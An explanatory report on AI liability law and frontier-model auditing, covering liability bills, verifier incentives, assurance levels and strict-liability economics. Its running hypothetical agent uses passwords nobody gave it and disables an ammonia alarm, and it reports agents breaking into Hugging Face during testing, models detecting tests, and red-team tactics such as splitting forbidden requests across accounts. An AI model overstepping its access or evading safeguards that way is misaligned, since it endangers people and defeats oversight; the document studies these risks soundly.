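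The developer must publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the model, and a model specification, which sets out how it wants the model to behave. It can withhold trade secrets unrelated to safety. It must also warn professionals about known weaknesses and keep its documents up to date. The developer loses the immunity if it acts recklessly or commits wilful misconduct or fraud.

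If a hospital's program missed a patient's tumour, the patient could still sue the radiologist for malpractice but usually couldn't sue the developer. This makes some sense when the radiologist can check the program's work, but less if the program finds patterns that no radiologist can see. Nobody has to verify the developer's documents before the immunity applies, so the bill relies on professionals to notice when a model card is wrong. The bill wouldn't affect the baker, because the warehouse wasn't a professional serving a client. The bill isn't known to have come to a vote, and it will lapse with the current Congress in January.

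An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have gone much further by shielding frontier developers from liability for very large disasters, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people or $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI supported the bill in the spring of 2026. A developer would have had to publish safety and transparency reports, and would have lost the protection if it had caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The ARCH Act does almost the reverse, making developers strictly liable for harm on much the same scale.

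Illinois instead enacted SB 315 (Steptoe, *State AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026), which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would require verification twice a year. If legislators can order the largest companies to accept audits, and some of those companies agree, they have less reason to offer protection from lawsuits in exchange for participation. The argument for offering it is stronger for smaller firms and for safety standards well above the legal minimum, because legislators are less likely to impose those requirements.

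### Verifiers that compete for clients

A certifier paid by the companies it judges has a reason to be lenient. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that competing certifiers could lower their standards to attract business. Under the bill's March 2025 text, each certifier would also have audited its own independence, and the harshest penalty for misconduct would have been losing its designation.

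Ohio's bill responds by requiring the attorney general to revoke a verifier's licence if a system it approved causes material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent. One accident could therefore put a lenient verifier out of business, but it could do the same to a good verifier that was unlucky. The verifier's other clients would probably lose their protection at the same time, since the presumption requires a licensed verifier. To avoid that, the attorney general could use another clause, which gives the verifier a chance to correct the problem first.

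California's final law forbids verifiers from accepting fees that depend on an assessment's result, which prevents the most obvious kind of corruption. But a verifier with a reputation for approving everyone could charge a flat fee and still win more customers than a strict one. BSA, a software trade group, complained that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. Anthropic has proposed paying evaluators from government money or a pooled fund, which would make their income less dependent on any one developer's approval.

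### Victims with nobody to sue

The Judiciary Committee's staff imagined a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. Under the original SB 813, the pedestrian's family couldn't have sued the company or the developer. Ohio's bill might allow a claim, because the company was arguably reckless and may have hidden the problems from the verifier, but it wouldn't allow one if the company had merely been careless.

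Supporters of a shield can answer that most victims get no compensation now. In an invented example, a type of AI system injures 100 people a year, and 20 of them win compensation. Certification with a full shield reduces the injuries to 60, but none of the 60 can win compensation. Preventing 40 injuries is a large benefit, but it comes with the loss of compensation for people who would have won their cases. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many accidents certification prevents, and there is no record of results from such a scheme for AI.

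Legislators could compensate victims in another way. Ball mentions the COVID vaccine as an innovation that depended on a liability waiver. The federal government paired that waiver with a fund for people seriously injured by the vaccine, but has rejected most claims. None of the state bills creates a fund for victims or requires certified developers to carry insurance. Scherer's proposal included a fund, even though it also let victims of certified systems sue for negligence.

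### Standards that go out of date

A certificate can also protect a developer that hasn't kept up with new safety methods. Suppose a verifier approves the baker's agent in January, and in June researchers publish a cheap method that stops agents from using passwords nobody gave them. The developer doesn't adopt it, and the ammonia leaks in December. In an ordinary negligence case, the baker could argue that a careful company would have adopted the method by then. Under Ohio's presumption, that argument wouldn't be enough unless the verifier had ordered the change or the developer had hidden a known weakness in its existing safeguards.

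The bill includes rules meant to keep standards current. A verifier can change its requirements as soon as it notifies the attorney general, who has six months to reject the change. Developers must report newly discovered risks, including those that appear when somebody retrains an approved model. The attorney general must revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods have become obsolete. These rules could work faster than new legislation, but they depend on a verifier that is willing to make its clients spend more and an attorney general who can tell when a testing method no longer works. Several groups doubted that California's attorney general had the technical knowledge for a similar job.

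The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the 2025 bill as a flexible alternative to heavy regulation, but warned against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify compliance. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, wanted courts to keep the power to judge the standard itself. They argued that a company that followed a verifier's good rules could already use its compliance as evidence that it had been careful, and they saw no reason why an injured person should lose her claim when the rules were poor or out of date.

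## How safety protocols would be verified before deployment

Aguirre's safe harbours, Ramakrishnan's compulsory oversight and the certification bills all rely on someone outside the company being able to check a frontier model before release and reach a sound conclusion. Nobody is known to run a full check yet. Companies, testers and governments carry out parts of it, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what a complete version would involve. Its authors include Weil, Ramakrishnan and Ball, who disagree about liability, but only the lead author, Miles Brundage, vouches for every claim. Several others work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably get more work if governments followed the paper's advice.

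Suppose the agent that injured the baker hasn't yet caused the ammonia leak. The developer has just trained it, using 4 × 10^26 operations, and wants to rent it to warehouses in a few months. In some early trials the agent used passwords that nobody had given it, and an engineer wrote a memo about this. A good check would reveal the problem before the agent had access to anyone's refrigeration controls.

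### What triggers a check

The law must first define which models need checking. The simplest method is to count the operations used in training, because a developer can estimate that number before training starts. A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover the agent. But the count is becoming a worse guide to danger. Early rules focused on pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on tasks and rewarded for success, and on giving a finished model more computing time for each answer.

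A law could use measured ability instead. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) is no more than a year behind the best. The threshold then rises as the field advances. However, someone has to test a model's ability to find out whether it needs safety testing, and the number of systems covered would vary with the speed of progress. The definition would also exclude a model that was strong in virology but scored badly on everything else, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that separate thresholds for particular dangers might be needed.

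California's SB 53 also takes the developer's size into account, placing its heaviest duties on companies whose training runs pass 10^26 operations and whose revenue exceeded $500 million the year before. Like the ARCH Act's threshold, this keeps the burden off startups but leaves out dangerous models from small companies. A sensible law might use computing power as a rough filter and let expert officials quickly exempt models that turn out to be harmless.

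A check that begins only when a company wants to sell its model may come too late. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any customer could use them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine models that a company is still developing or uses only internally.

### The safety protocol and the safety case

The developer first submits its safety protocol, which it should have written before it knew how the model would turn out. The protocol sets out which abilities the developer considers dangerous, how it tests for them, what safeguards each one requires, and who can stop a release. Twelve companies published or updated such documents in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

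A verifier can check whether a company followed its protocol, but a company with a weak protocol could easily pass. The law does little to prevent this. SB 53 relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers government bodies to verify what they say, according to *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting the law into practice (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Brundage and colleagues found few rules anywhere about what a protocol must contain. They also found that companies often set the threshold for unacceptable risk very high and make vague claims about their safeguards. They mention a proposal for governments to set the maximum acceptable risk and let private bodies work out how to stay below it.

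The safety case applies the protocol to one system. For the agent, the developer might argue that it is safe to let the agent run a building's equipment, on three grounds:

- the agent doesn't use passwords that nobody gave it, as shown by 2,000 trial runs in which passwords were lying around;
- if it did use one, a separate program would block any command to a safety alarm, as shown by tests of that program;
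- if the block failed, the company's staff would notice and stop the agent within ten minutes, as shown by a drill.

The verifier looks for the weak step. The trials may have used office computers, with no industrial controls. The blocking program may recognise fire alarms but not ammonia alarms. Ten minutes may be too long for someone breathing ammonia. The verifier may never learn of the engineer's memo, but if it does, it should also ask why the behaviour described there is missing from the developer's results for the 2,000 runs.

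### Testing abilities, safeguards and security

Testers usually want to know the worst that a model can do, so they need a version without safeguards. They give it tools and plenty of time, and set it tasks such as breaking into a practice network or planning the production of a pathogen. To test the agent, they might build a simulated warehouse with a password in a maintenance file and a reward for saving electricity, then see what it does over several hundred simulated nights.

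They then put the safeguards back and attack them, a practice called red-teaming. A tester might disguise a forbidden request, or split it into harmless-looking parts and send each from a different account. The verifier has to keep its test questions secret from the developer, who could otherwise train a model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues suggest hiding distinctive "canary" data in the tests so that verifiers can later check whether a model was trained on them. Even secret tests have become less reliable, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

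Security needs its own tests, because a company can protect its public service well and still leave the model's weights on a poorly guarded internal server. A thief who copied the weights could run the agent without any of the safeguards the verifier had tested. For these tests, the verifier can use the methods of the specialists companies already hire to break into ordinary computer systems.

Brundage and colleagues think a verifier should assess the whole company, since a true finding about one model can still mislead. For example, the developer might submit the version of the agent that it sells to warehouses while giving one large customer a version with wider permissions and fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues would therefore also have auditors examine how the company uses its computing hardware and makes decisions about safety. This broader check would cover four kinds of risk: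 deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour like the agent's, theft or tampering, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It would also cost more and expose more of the company's secrets.

### What the verifier can see

Most outside testers today have black-box access, which means they can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access lets them see some of its internal workings or training records, and white-box access lets them examine its weights.

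A tester with black-box access would find the agent's password problem only if a simulated warehouse happened to trigger it. A tester who could also read the company's incident records and interview its engineers would probably learn about it within days.

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving auditors access, because leaked weights could help competitors and criminals. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the developer's premises or on laptops it monitors, and splitting the job so that few people see everything. Companies planning a merger already share secrets with "clean teams", who play no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried software that protects both the model and the tests, though only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

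If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. This rule doesn't help when the auditor doesn't know that a document exists. To find such documents, Brundage and colleagues rely on random samples of company records, and on protected channels and possibly cash rewards for whistleblowers.

### Four levels of assurance

Deeper access costs more, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that outsiders can use to judge how much confidence an audit deserves. Their prices are rough estimates.

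| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to bring out; differences between documents and practice; any concealment |
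| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; about $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of training records; full safety cases; past incidents; interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; favourable results picked from many tests | Secret training runs; problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
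| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Several independent teams; surprise inspections; tamper-evident records; checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the front. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even a suspicious foreign government, for example if the United States and China agreed on common safety rules. Auditors could already work at AAL-1 in January 2026, and an early example was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work.

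At AAL-1, an auditor would mostly trust the developer's account of its 2,000 trials. At AAL-2, it would repeat a sample of them, ask for records of earlier incidents, and interview the engineers. It would have continuous access to the company's internal messages about safety only at AAL-3, where it could read the memo itself. The baker would have had a fair chance of protection at AAL-2 and a better one at AAL-3. But if somebody at the company had hidden the memo, an AAL-2 auditor would probably have missed it.

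The prices seem low for companies that train frontier models, so a shortage of testers may be the greater obstacle. Auditors could not meet the demand if every frontier developer requested AAL-3 now. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide specialize in testing the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20.

### The decision and its conditions

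Suppose the agent in the simulated warehouse used a stray password on 6 of 400 nights and switched off an alarm on one of those six. The verifier sends the developer a draft report. The developer can correct factual errors or supply missing evidence, and the record should include any objections. If the two sides still disagree, they could go to arbitration.

Brundage and colleagues want the final report to state its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and any recommended repairs. The company's board would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.

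Under a licensing scheme, an official would use the report to approve or refuse the agent's release. Under a certification scheme, the verifier would decide whether to issue a certificate, which might bring protection from lawsuits. An outright refusal seems excessive here if a cheap repair exists. The verifier could approve the agent on condition that the developer blocks all access to safety equipment, tests the block on ammonia systems, and keeps the agent out of buildings with dangerous chemicals until it passes again.

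### Monitoring and new checks

The approval can go out of date quickly. Suppose the developer rents out the repaired agent in March. In May the developer starts sending routine tasks to a cheaper model, and in July it gives the agent a tool that can directly change the settings of industrial controllers. The verifier examined neither change. Brundage and colleagues note that companies often update a system without giving outside testers a chance to reassess it first.

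One proposal is to check each part of a company as often as it changes. An auditor might review management and safety culture once or twice a year, while a new training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the AI system's everyday behaviour, and could compare the system's answers with earlier ones to detect a change of model.

Each certificate would also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the permitted uses. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower status until someone reviewed it. The agent's cheaper model might need only a rerun of the simulated warehouse. The controller tool would need a new safety case, because the program that blocks commands to alarms may not detect commands sent by the new route. If a customer reported that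 the agent had muted a smoke detector, the verifier should investigate even if the software had not changed.

There is still no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material. If the threshold is too low, developers will spend their time on paperwork for trivial updates. If it is too high, a series of small changes could make the approved agent quite different without review. Scherer's older proposal avoids the question by limiting each certificate to the exact version examined.

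### Who should do the checking

A government body, licensed private verifiers or auditors hired by the developer could run the same tests. These arrangements differ mainly in their incentives and in what happens after a bad result.

| | Government body that can refuse | Licensed private verifiers | Auditors hired by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Usually the developer; possibly insurers or an industry levy | The developer |
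| Who appoints the checkers | The government | The developer, from a licensed list, or the regulator | The developer |
| Who sees secrets | Officials, including some with access to classified information | The verifier's staff; the licensing body may see full reports | Whoever the contract allows |
| Who answers for a wrong decision | Ministers or agency heads, politically | The verifier, which can lose its licence and perhaps face lawsuits | The auditor, through its contract and reputation |

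A government body has the clearest advantage over a hired auditor when a developer doesn't like the test results. If tests show that an AI agent disables alarms, officials can keep it off the market, whereas an auditor can only report the problem and the developer can release the agent anyway.

But governments have trouble hiring enough specialists and adapting as fast as the industry does. An agency that falls behind may rely on the developer's own tests. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning against letting a company certify too much of its own work. They also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. If officials wrongly approved the agent, the baker would have little chance of compensation from the government, because American law makes it hard to sue over an official's judgement. She could still sue the developer, unless the scheme protected the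 developer from such claims.

An auditor that the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to upset it, even if the fee is flat, because the auditor needs the developer's permission to examine its next model. Accounting firms had the same problem before Enron collapsed. In some fields, auditors try not to earn more than 10% or 15% of their fees from one client, but auditors of frontier AI would find this difficult because they have few potential clients. Current practice is close to letting developers choose and pay their auditors. The contracts are confidential and their terms vary, and some companies don't name the testers they used.

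Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They want a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to inspect accounting firms. It would set standards for AI auditors, check their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They don't choose a method of paying auditors, but they favour moving away from direct payment by the developer and wanted progress on this by the end of 2026. They consider insurers promising, because an insurer loses money if an auditor underestimates a risk. That seems right for accidents like the baker's, but less so for catastrophes with losses beyond what any policy would cover.

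Lawsuits could also put pressure on private verifiers. If a verifier had carelessly approved the agent, the baker might sue both the verifier and the developer. But verifiers usually have much less money than developers, and the threat of one enormous claim could make good firms refuse to examine the most dangerous models. Brundage and colleagues therefore support limited protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as victims can still sue at least one of the developer and the auditor. They warn that giving developers broad protection from liability in return for shallow audits would make matters worse.

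Licensed verifiers look like the best compromise for routine checks, but only if someone other than the developer chooses them and an official can act on their findings. The Ohio and Minnesota bills do much more to reward a good result than to stop a release after a bad one.

### The American and British testing bodies

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, test frontier models, but neither is known to have the legal power to block a release. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Brundage and colleagues credit both bodies with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release, so voluntary testing can do some good.

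The American body looked rather weak by November 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. A tester that answers to politicians could also face pressure, so replacing a developer's auditor with a government one doesn't guarantee independence.

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The government didn't release the document or say what measures testers would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI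 models remains hidden*), so outsiders can't tell whether the agent would pass or whether testers would notice that it uses stray passwords.

Six AI companies signed a separate accord with President Trump on 29 September, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, stresses that the promises are voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as telling companies to police themselves. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

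Britain's institute has more resources but still depends on companies' consent for access to their models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, reported in September that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give the institute access to its new models. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The agent's developer could also refuse access and still begin renting the agent out.

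### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to make much of this process compulsory. In September he argued that companies must slow down in improving their models so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law that would require developers to assess their models' risks and submit to outside tests and audits. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

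Inside evaluators could make a large difference. Amodei's September plan would give them access like an employee's, so an evaluator at the agent's developer might have heard about the password problem in casual conversation with staff. This arrangement falls between AAL-2 and AAL-3, depending on how much of the company the evaluators can examine and whether they can publish what they find. They might grow friendly with the people they work beside, so they would need an outside employer and a set date to leave.

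The power to block training would let officials act much earlier than a check before sale would. This power would matter most for a model that could escape or attack other computers while its developer was still testing it. But officials would have to predict a model's abilities before it existed, with less evidence than a verifier has about a finished model.

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then build even better ones. If a company immediately uses each new model to build its successor, the successor may be finished before anyone has properly examined the new model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for many AAL-1 audits and perhaps a quick AAL-2 audit.

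Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses any model that advances the frontier for research to make future models more capable. That is too short even for a typical AAL-1 audit. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the 14 days could increase over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026).

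Some critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants development to stop. He imagines six more generations of Anthropic's models before AI reaches a critical level of ability. With a 14-day wait for each, the total delay would be 84 days.

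The opposite criticism is that the plan serves Anthropic. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) similarly describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company, and reports that the idea was poorly received outside Anthropic. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic has faced this accusation before because of its support for regulation.

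The charge of regulatory capture has some merit. A rich company can afford audits, lawyers and office space for evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and Anthropic already does some of what the law would require. It also knows a great deal about testing models, so officials might copy its methods and treat other approaches as unsafe. But a law could exempt small developers, and an audit at AAL-2 prices wouldn't keep out a company that could afford to train a frontier model. The waiting period would probably hurt the leading companies most, because they have much stronger models to deploy and rivals could use the time to catch up. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by having an independent body write the tests and assign evaluators to each developer.

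## How strict liability would change a developer's choices

Outside evaluators can check a developer's precautions, but the developer would usually still decide how many models to build, which customers to accept and how widely to run each one. Supporters of strict liability think it would improve these decisions in a way that negligence liability can't. Shavell (1980) set out the economic argument for this view in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*.

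### How many models to release

Shavell distinguishes care, which is the precautions someone takes each time he does something risky, from the activity level, which is how much of it he does. A driver takes care by keeping to a safe speed, and his activity level is the number of miles he drives.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can release up to five models a year. If one of them causes an accident, strangers lose $1 billion. The chance of an accident is 6% for each model if the developer spends nothing on its safety, 3% if it spends $10 million, and 2% if it spends $30 million. The average harm per model is $60 million, $30 million or $20 million. Adding the safety spending gives totals of $60 million, $40 million and $50 million, so $10 million is the best amount to spend.

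Both liability rules lead the developer to spend $10 million on safety. Under strict liability, the developer bears both its safety spending and the expected accident damages, so it chooses the amount that makes their total lowest. Under negligence, if courts treat $10 million as reasonable care, a developer that spends that much owes nothing after an accident, while one that spends nothing pays $60 million on average. Spending $30 million would not reduce the developer's liability under negligence any further.

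The developer releases fewer models under strict liability, because each one costs it an average of $40 million, compared with $10 million under negligence.

| Model | Profit before safety costs and damages | Profit under negligence | Average profit under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 million | $110 million | $80 million |
| 2 | $70 million | $60 million | $30 million |
| 3 | $45 million | $35 million | $5 million |
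| 4 | $25 million | $15 million | –$15 million |
| 5 | $5 million | –$5 million | –$35 million |

The developer releases four models under negligence and three under strict liability. Model 4 earns it $15 million under negligence but causes an average of $30 million in harm to strangers, so society would be better off without it.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) gives the general formula. Let *z* be the number of models, *b(z)* the benefit from releasing them, *x* the spending on care for each, *p(x)* the chance that each causes an accident, and *h* the harm from an accident. Society does best when *b(z) – z(x + p(x)h)* is as large as possible. A strictly liable developer bears all of these costs, so it has reason to choose the best values of both *x* and *z*. Under negligence, it spends the amount the courts require, *c*, and then maximises *b(z) – zc*, which leaves out *z × p(c)h*,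 the expected harm from releases made with the required care.

The result assumes that the developer can pay for any accident, that courts make no mistakes, and that lawsuits cost nothing. It also assumes that the developer's profit reflects all the good its models do, which Ramakrishnan disputes.

The argument is strongest when the victims are third parties. If an agent's accidents hurt only the warehouses that rent it, and the warehouses know the risk, they will treat the expected losses as part of the price and rent fewer agents, even under a negligence rule. The baker injured by the ammonia leak had no say in how many agents were rented. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Weil describes him as more concerned with harm to third parties than with how AI companies serve their customers.

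Victims can also choose how much risk to run. If they can recover all their losses as long as they are careful, they have no reason to expose themselves to the risk less often. Shavell uses this to explain why courts reserve strict liability for activities like blasting and keeping wild animals. These activities are unusual, while their victims are leading ordinary lives that nobody wants them to give up. A baker at work fits this description of a victim well, but a hospital that connects hundreds of machines to the internet and is then attacked by an AI agent fits it less well.

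### Whether a court can call the release careless

Shavell thinks courts leave the activity level out of negligence because they would struggle to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much a company ought to produce. Weil points out that when an SUV injures someone, courts don't ask whether the driver's enjoyment of a heavier vehicle justified the extra danger to others. He expects them to treat AI similarly, asking whether a developer left out an available technique that would have prevented the injury, but probably not whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all when anyone knows so little about making it safe.

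If nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour that caused an accident, the victim cannot identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil concludes that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" in such cases.

Ramakrishnan thinks this misstates the law. Releasing an unpredictable model can be described as too much activity, but he finds it more natural to call it careless AI development. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites a British judge who said in 1951 that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground at all if doing so creates a substantial risk. California's standard jury instructions tell jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and don't mention the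 economists' distinction.

He adds that people accept the risk from someone driving for pleasure, but do not customarily accept the risk from a dangerous AI system. A developer that told a jury it couldn't have prevented its model's behaviour would risk punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no case about a misbehaving model in which the developer had tried this defence. Each developer had said that it took reasonable precautions.

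Weil's precedents are weaker than they look. The woman hit by a ball in the cricket case lost because the judges thought the risk was too small. The Pennsylvania test concerns drugs that nobody should take, whereas a frontier model may be useful to nearly all its customers. The defence that developers use also supports Weil. In its answer in *Raine*, OpenAI says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly and that the model passed. If a jury accepts a defence like that, the developer pays nothing for harm from the dangers that remained after the tests.

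However, Shavell's theory allows for Ramakrishnan's answer. The activity level matters in the theory only because courts usually leave it out of the standard of care, and Shavell notes that they sometimes include it when the right level is obvious. Weil's argument therefore holds only if judges consider just missing precautions and careful developers' models remain seriously dangerous. Ramakrishnan's holds only if judges let juries consider whether a company should have released a model at all, and if those juries can weigh the model's total benefits against its risks with some accuracy. To find that releasing model 4 was careless, for example, a jury would have to work out that its $25 million of profit was less than the $40 million it cost society.

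Ramakrishnan is more convincing about a single release with a large known risk than about the scale on which a company uses a model. Suppose a carefully made agent does an average of $50 of harm to strangers per warehouse each month. Under strict liability, the developer would charge each warehouse about $50 more a month, and warehouses that didn't find the agent worth the extra money would stop using it. Under negligence, the price wouldn't include this harm, and a jury is very unlikely to call a developer careless for serving 10,000 warehouses instead of 8,000.

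Safety research raises a similar problem, because Shavell's argument applies to anything courts leave out of the standard of care. Courts can demand more than an industry's usual practice. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 case in which a tugboat breached its duty of care by lacking a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one. But the radio already existed, and a court could compare its price with the value of the lost cargo. A court would find it much harder to decide how much a developer should have spent looking for a safeguard that might not exist.

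Ramakrishnan also argues that a negligence rule gives cautious people more influence inside a company, because its chief lawyer can tell executives that better testing may protect the company from having to pay after a disaster. Under strict liability, Ramakrishnan expects businesspeople and programmers to make more of the decisions about testing. But the lawyer could still point out that better testing prevents accidents the company would have to pay for. Ramakrishnan's argument is strongest for disasters so large that the company couldn't pay for them anyway.

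### Evidence from medical products

No known study compares how AI developers behave under strict liability and under negligence. The best evidence about liability and innovation comes from medicine, and it mostly shows what happens when companies face more or fewer lawsuits, rather than when the law changes from negligence to strict liability.

The most worrying example for supporters of strict liability comes from medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with them. Many patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied Vitek with polymer. Makers of silicone breast implants and their suppliers had similar trouble. A growing number of companies stopped selling materials for other implants because they feared lawsuits.

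*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It excluded jaw and breast implants, which had caused the lawsuits, to measure the effect on other implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could buy materials from foreign suppliers more easily. This makes it less likely that falling demand explains the result.

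In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't subtract the cost of injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

They mention AI as a field where the same thing could happen. Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells a general-purpose input to many industries, and its customers include small companies that could go bankrupt after an accident. Under the ARCH Act, which exempts companies that only deploy a model, the developer might refuse to sell to water utilities. That would be a loss if the model was safe enough for the utilities, but supporters of the Act would welcome the refusal if it wasn't. Unlike DuPont, which had no part in designing the implants,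 an AI developer can retrain its model or block a dangerous use.

In a later study of lawsuits against device makers, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced mass litigation. While the lawsuits lasted, about seven years on average, a sued company was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the affected category. For competitors in that category, the drop was about half as large. The sued companies' applications in other categories did not decline, and those in the affected category recovered from about the second year after the litigation ended.

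Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits also seemed safer. A smaller share of their reported problems involved injury or death, though the researchers didn't know how many patients had used each device. Companies also filed more patents related to safety during the litigation.

These results suggest that lawsuits can redirect innovation without stopping it, but that conclusion may be too optimistic for AI. A company that delays a new hip implant can keep selling pacemakers. A frontier developer may use one model for medical advice, programming and warehouse management, so a lawsuit over one use could delay an improvement to all of them. The device companies also needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling their products, so the study doesn't show how well liability works alone.

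Earlier research found that liability can encourage innovation. In the 1980s, large American companies with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research. Later, medical device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, perhaps because doctors had less reason to want safer equipment. These findings are evidence against a general version of the claim, which Weil attributes to Frazier, that liability rules would stifle innovation.

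Vaccines are a better example for critics of strict liability. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the makers of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough faced nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, and two of the three American manufacturers left the market. In 1986 Congress restricted lawsuits against vaccine manufacturers and created a scheme, funded by a tax on each dose, that compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault.

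Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by Amy Finkelstein, which linked three policies meant to increase vaccination to a 2.5-fold rise in clinical trials of new vaccines. One was the compensation scheme. The other two, an official recommendation to vaccinate infants against hepatitis B and Medicare coverage of flu vaccines, increased demand directly, so the overall figure doesn't show how much protection from lawsuits contributed.

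Vaccine makers earned little from each dose compared with what they might owe for one injured child. The same may be true of cheap medical advice from a chatbot, but the comparison is weaker for a company that earns billions from a model and can afford to make it safer. The vaccine scheme still compensated victims, so it isn't a precedent for leaving people like the baker with nothing.

### Looking for risks and writing them down

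A company that investigates a danger may create evidence against itself, including evidence that its product caused an injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is worse for AI than for drugs, cars or chemicals, because regulators in those industries can require companies to test their products or disclose hazards.

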